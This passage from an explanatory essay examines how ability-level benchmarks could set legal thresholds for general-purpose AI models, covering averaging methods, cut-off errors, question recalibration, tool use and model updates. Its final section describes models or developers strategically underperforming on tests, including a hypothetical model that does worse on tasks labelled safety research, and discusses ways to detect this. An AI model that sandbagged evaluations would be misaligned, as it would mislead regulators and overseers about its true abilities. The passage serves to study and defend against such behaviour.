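They then compared three ways of averaging a model's levels. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, lets a strength make up for a weakness. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result. The last two penalise weaknesses, the harmonic mean more heavily. System X's invented scores of 80, 10, 5 and 5 have an arithmetic mean of 25, a geometric mean of about 12 and a harmonic mean of about 8. The rat's more even scores give 60, 59 and 58.

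The table shows eight of the 15 language models in the study. All are now far behind the leading models, but they still show how a cut-off behaves.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes |
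| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | No |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No |

The choice of average makes almost no difference, because these models were about equally good in all four domains. The cut-off matters much more. On the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four pass at 4.0 and only o1 passes at 4.5.

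Burden and colleagues don't recommend a cut-off, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models people intuitively think of as general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But all three of GPT-4o's averages in their table are below 4.0. They varied the cut-off in steps of 0.25, and the highest one those averages would clear is 3.75.

With a cut-off of 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters counts as general-purpose, but LLaMA-3.1-405B, with about 29 times as many, does not. This is probably because the four domains include reasoning but not knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improves its reasoning even if it is small. Excluding LLaMA-3.1-405B is hard to reconcile with Recital 98 of the AI Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount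 of data in the usual way, should count as general.

Burden and colleagues also consider pass-or-fail rules, such as requiring a model to reach the cut-off in three of the four domains. Suppose one model has levels of 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 3.5, and another has 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 6.0. The first passes the three-domain rule even though it averages only 3.95, while the second averages 4.43 but fails because it reaches the cut-off in just one domain. The three-domain rule probably suits an animal scale better, because the regulator only has to check whether the system has reached the rat's level in each domain, without adding a level of memory to a level of attention.

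### Errors near the cut-off

GPT-4o scores 0.10 below the cut-off of 4.0 and the distilled model scores 0.13 above it, so small errors could change either result. An examiner can use only a sample of the possible questions, and models answer partly at random. The language models that rate the questions and mark the answers also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 marks by hand and found that 98% were correct, after dropping the questions on which their two marking models disagreed.

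Suppose the test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is level 4.0. A system whose true level is 4.05 will score below 4.0 in about 31% of tests. If the errors are independent, a developer who tests it three times in private has about a 67% chance of getting at least one score below 4.0, and could submit only that one. The regulator should therefore run the tests itself or require the developer to submit every result.

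The regulator can burden the developer of a system that is below the threshold, or miss a system that is above it, and these mistakes rarely do equal harm. If missing a system does 20 times as much harm as burdening a developer unnecessarily, the regulator should impose the duty whenever the chance that the system is above the threshold is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. With errors of 0.1, and assuming that every true level near the threshold was equally likely beforehand, the chance reaches 5% at a score of about 3.83. The threshold would still be level 4.0, but the cut-off would be 3.83, with GPT-4o above it and LLaMA-3.1-405B below it. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the cut-off should be 4.0.

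So a duty that is easy for developers to meet, such as registration, should have a lower cut-off than one that could keep a useful product off the market, even if both are meant for systems at the same level. For heavier duties, the regulator could retest any system that scores close to the cut-off and average the results, since the average of four independent tests has half the error of one.

### Replacing the questions without moving the level

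Burden and colleagues wanted their approach to stay relevant for about two years, which is a long time given how fast the leading score on the Epoch index has been rising. A regulator would probably have to review its tests every six months.

The most obvious reason is saturation. ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, already averaged 5.33. That figure depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues fitted their curves. They assumed that every model's success rate would fall to zero by level 20, and gave that assumption half of the total weight. Today's leading models would presumably also score above level 5, where there is little data to fit the curve.

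In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues proposed a second rubric, from level 5 to level 10+, for the hardest questions. A human norm can't extend that far. If level 3 is 1 person in 1,000, then level 9 is 1 in a billion, or about eight people alive today, and level 10 is fewer than one. Any test of the highest levels would need some other reference point.

Saturation is less of a problem for a low threshold. If every leading model gets nearly all the level 4 questions right, the test can't rank them, but it still shows that they are above level 4. A rat-level test could stay in use long after most systems had passed it, provided developers hadn't trained their systems on the answers.

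New questions can accidentally make the cut-off easier or harder to reach. To prevent this, the examiner can give the old and new questions to the same group of systems. If they score 0.2 higher on the new set, the examiner subtracts 0.2 from future scores on it. The same check is necessary when the language model that rates the questions changes. If a new rater put every question 0.2 of a level higher than GPT-4o did, every system's measured ability would rise by 0.2. GPT-4o's own average would go from 3.90 to 4.10, so it would pass a cut-off of 4.0 without having improved.

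For an animal scale, a new apparatus would normally require testing new rats. The regulator could avoid this by generating mazes with different layouts but the same number of arms, and occasionally checking that rats find them equally hard.

Moving the threshold is a separate, political decision. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating it periodically as models improve and policy changes, and suggest publishing the reasons. But a regulator that raises the threshold just because too many systems have reached it will release developers from their duties while their systems are as dangerous as before.

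### Tools and updates after the test

A system can also change after grading. Burden and colleagues note that web search lets a model find information it lacks, and a calculator can make up for weak arithmetic. They recommend that examiners specify in advance the same set of tools for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but customers may later connect the model to better tools. For a legal grade, the regulator should also test the model with the strongest tools its users are likely to add.

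Developers also retrain their models. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider two ways of deciding when a changed model should count as new. The examiner can test both versions and compare their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or can estimate the change from how the developer made it, for example from the amount of extra training. Estimating usually takes fewer resources, but somebody first has to show that such figures predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of retraining can change a model, and doubt there will be one soon.

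Comparing answers to individual questions can reveal changes that a profile hides. Two versions of a model may each get half of the level 4 questions right, but different halves. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of retraining a model to make it highly proficient in chemical or biological weapons, or to remove its knowledge of them. The model's reasoning and comprehension levels might barely change, even though the danger would change a great deal.

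Small updates add up, too. If a model counts as new only when an update raises its level by 0.2, a developer could raise it by half a level through five updates of 0.1 without a new test. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one it graded, not the previous release. It could also give every grade an expiry date.

### Scores below true ability

All of these methods assume that the system is trying to succeed, but it may be underperforming strategically. A developer may hold a score down to avoid a duty, and a model may underperform without the developer's direction, especially if it recognises the test. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled environments with restricted access to the questions. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare the model for the test, but it doesn't prevent the model from underperforming deliberately.

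A model's effort could also depend on what the work appears to be for. In a hypothetical example, a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the examiner calls them ordinary programming, but only 40% of a matched set when the examiner calls them safety research. An examiner who used only the second set would underestimate the model's success rate by a third. The gap could also arise because the description confused the model, so the examiner would have to read the failed attempts before concluding that it held back on purpose.

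Animal researchers have long dealt with subjects that don't try. The apes in the ephemeral reward task hit the trays and refused to take part, and a rat that has just eaten may ignore the food at the end of a maze. These failures also understate ability, but they are easier to notice than a model's lack of effort, because a model can produce work that looks like an honest attempt. A rat has no reason to hide that it isn't trying, and an experimenter can see the uneaten food and test the rat again when it is hungry.

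The two kinds of failure also have opposite effects on an animal-equivalent grade. If the reference rats are bored, the rat level is set too low and more machines reach it, so some developers face duties they shouldn't. If the machine underperforms, it may not reach the level, and its developer then avoids a duty that should apply.

An examiner can look for underperformance by giving a model matched tasks with different stated purposes. The examiner can also check the model's ability profile, in which success should fall steadily as demands rise. If a model fails many level 2 questions but gets most of the level 4 ones right, the examiner should investigate, although a smooth curve doesn't rule out underperformance. The regulator can compare the test results with what customers report the model doing, and penalise developers who conceal better results.

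Even with these checks, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A system can't easily solve a hard, secret problem without the relevant ability, but it can fail for many other reasons. Macphail similarly asked for repeated failures under varied conditions before anyone ranked pigeons below monkeys. A regulator could apply the same standard to developers. One high score would be enough to impose a duty, but to avoid it, a developer would have to show that the system kept failing when examiners changed the wording, the tools and the stated purpose of the test.
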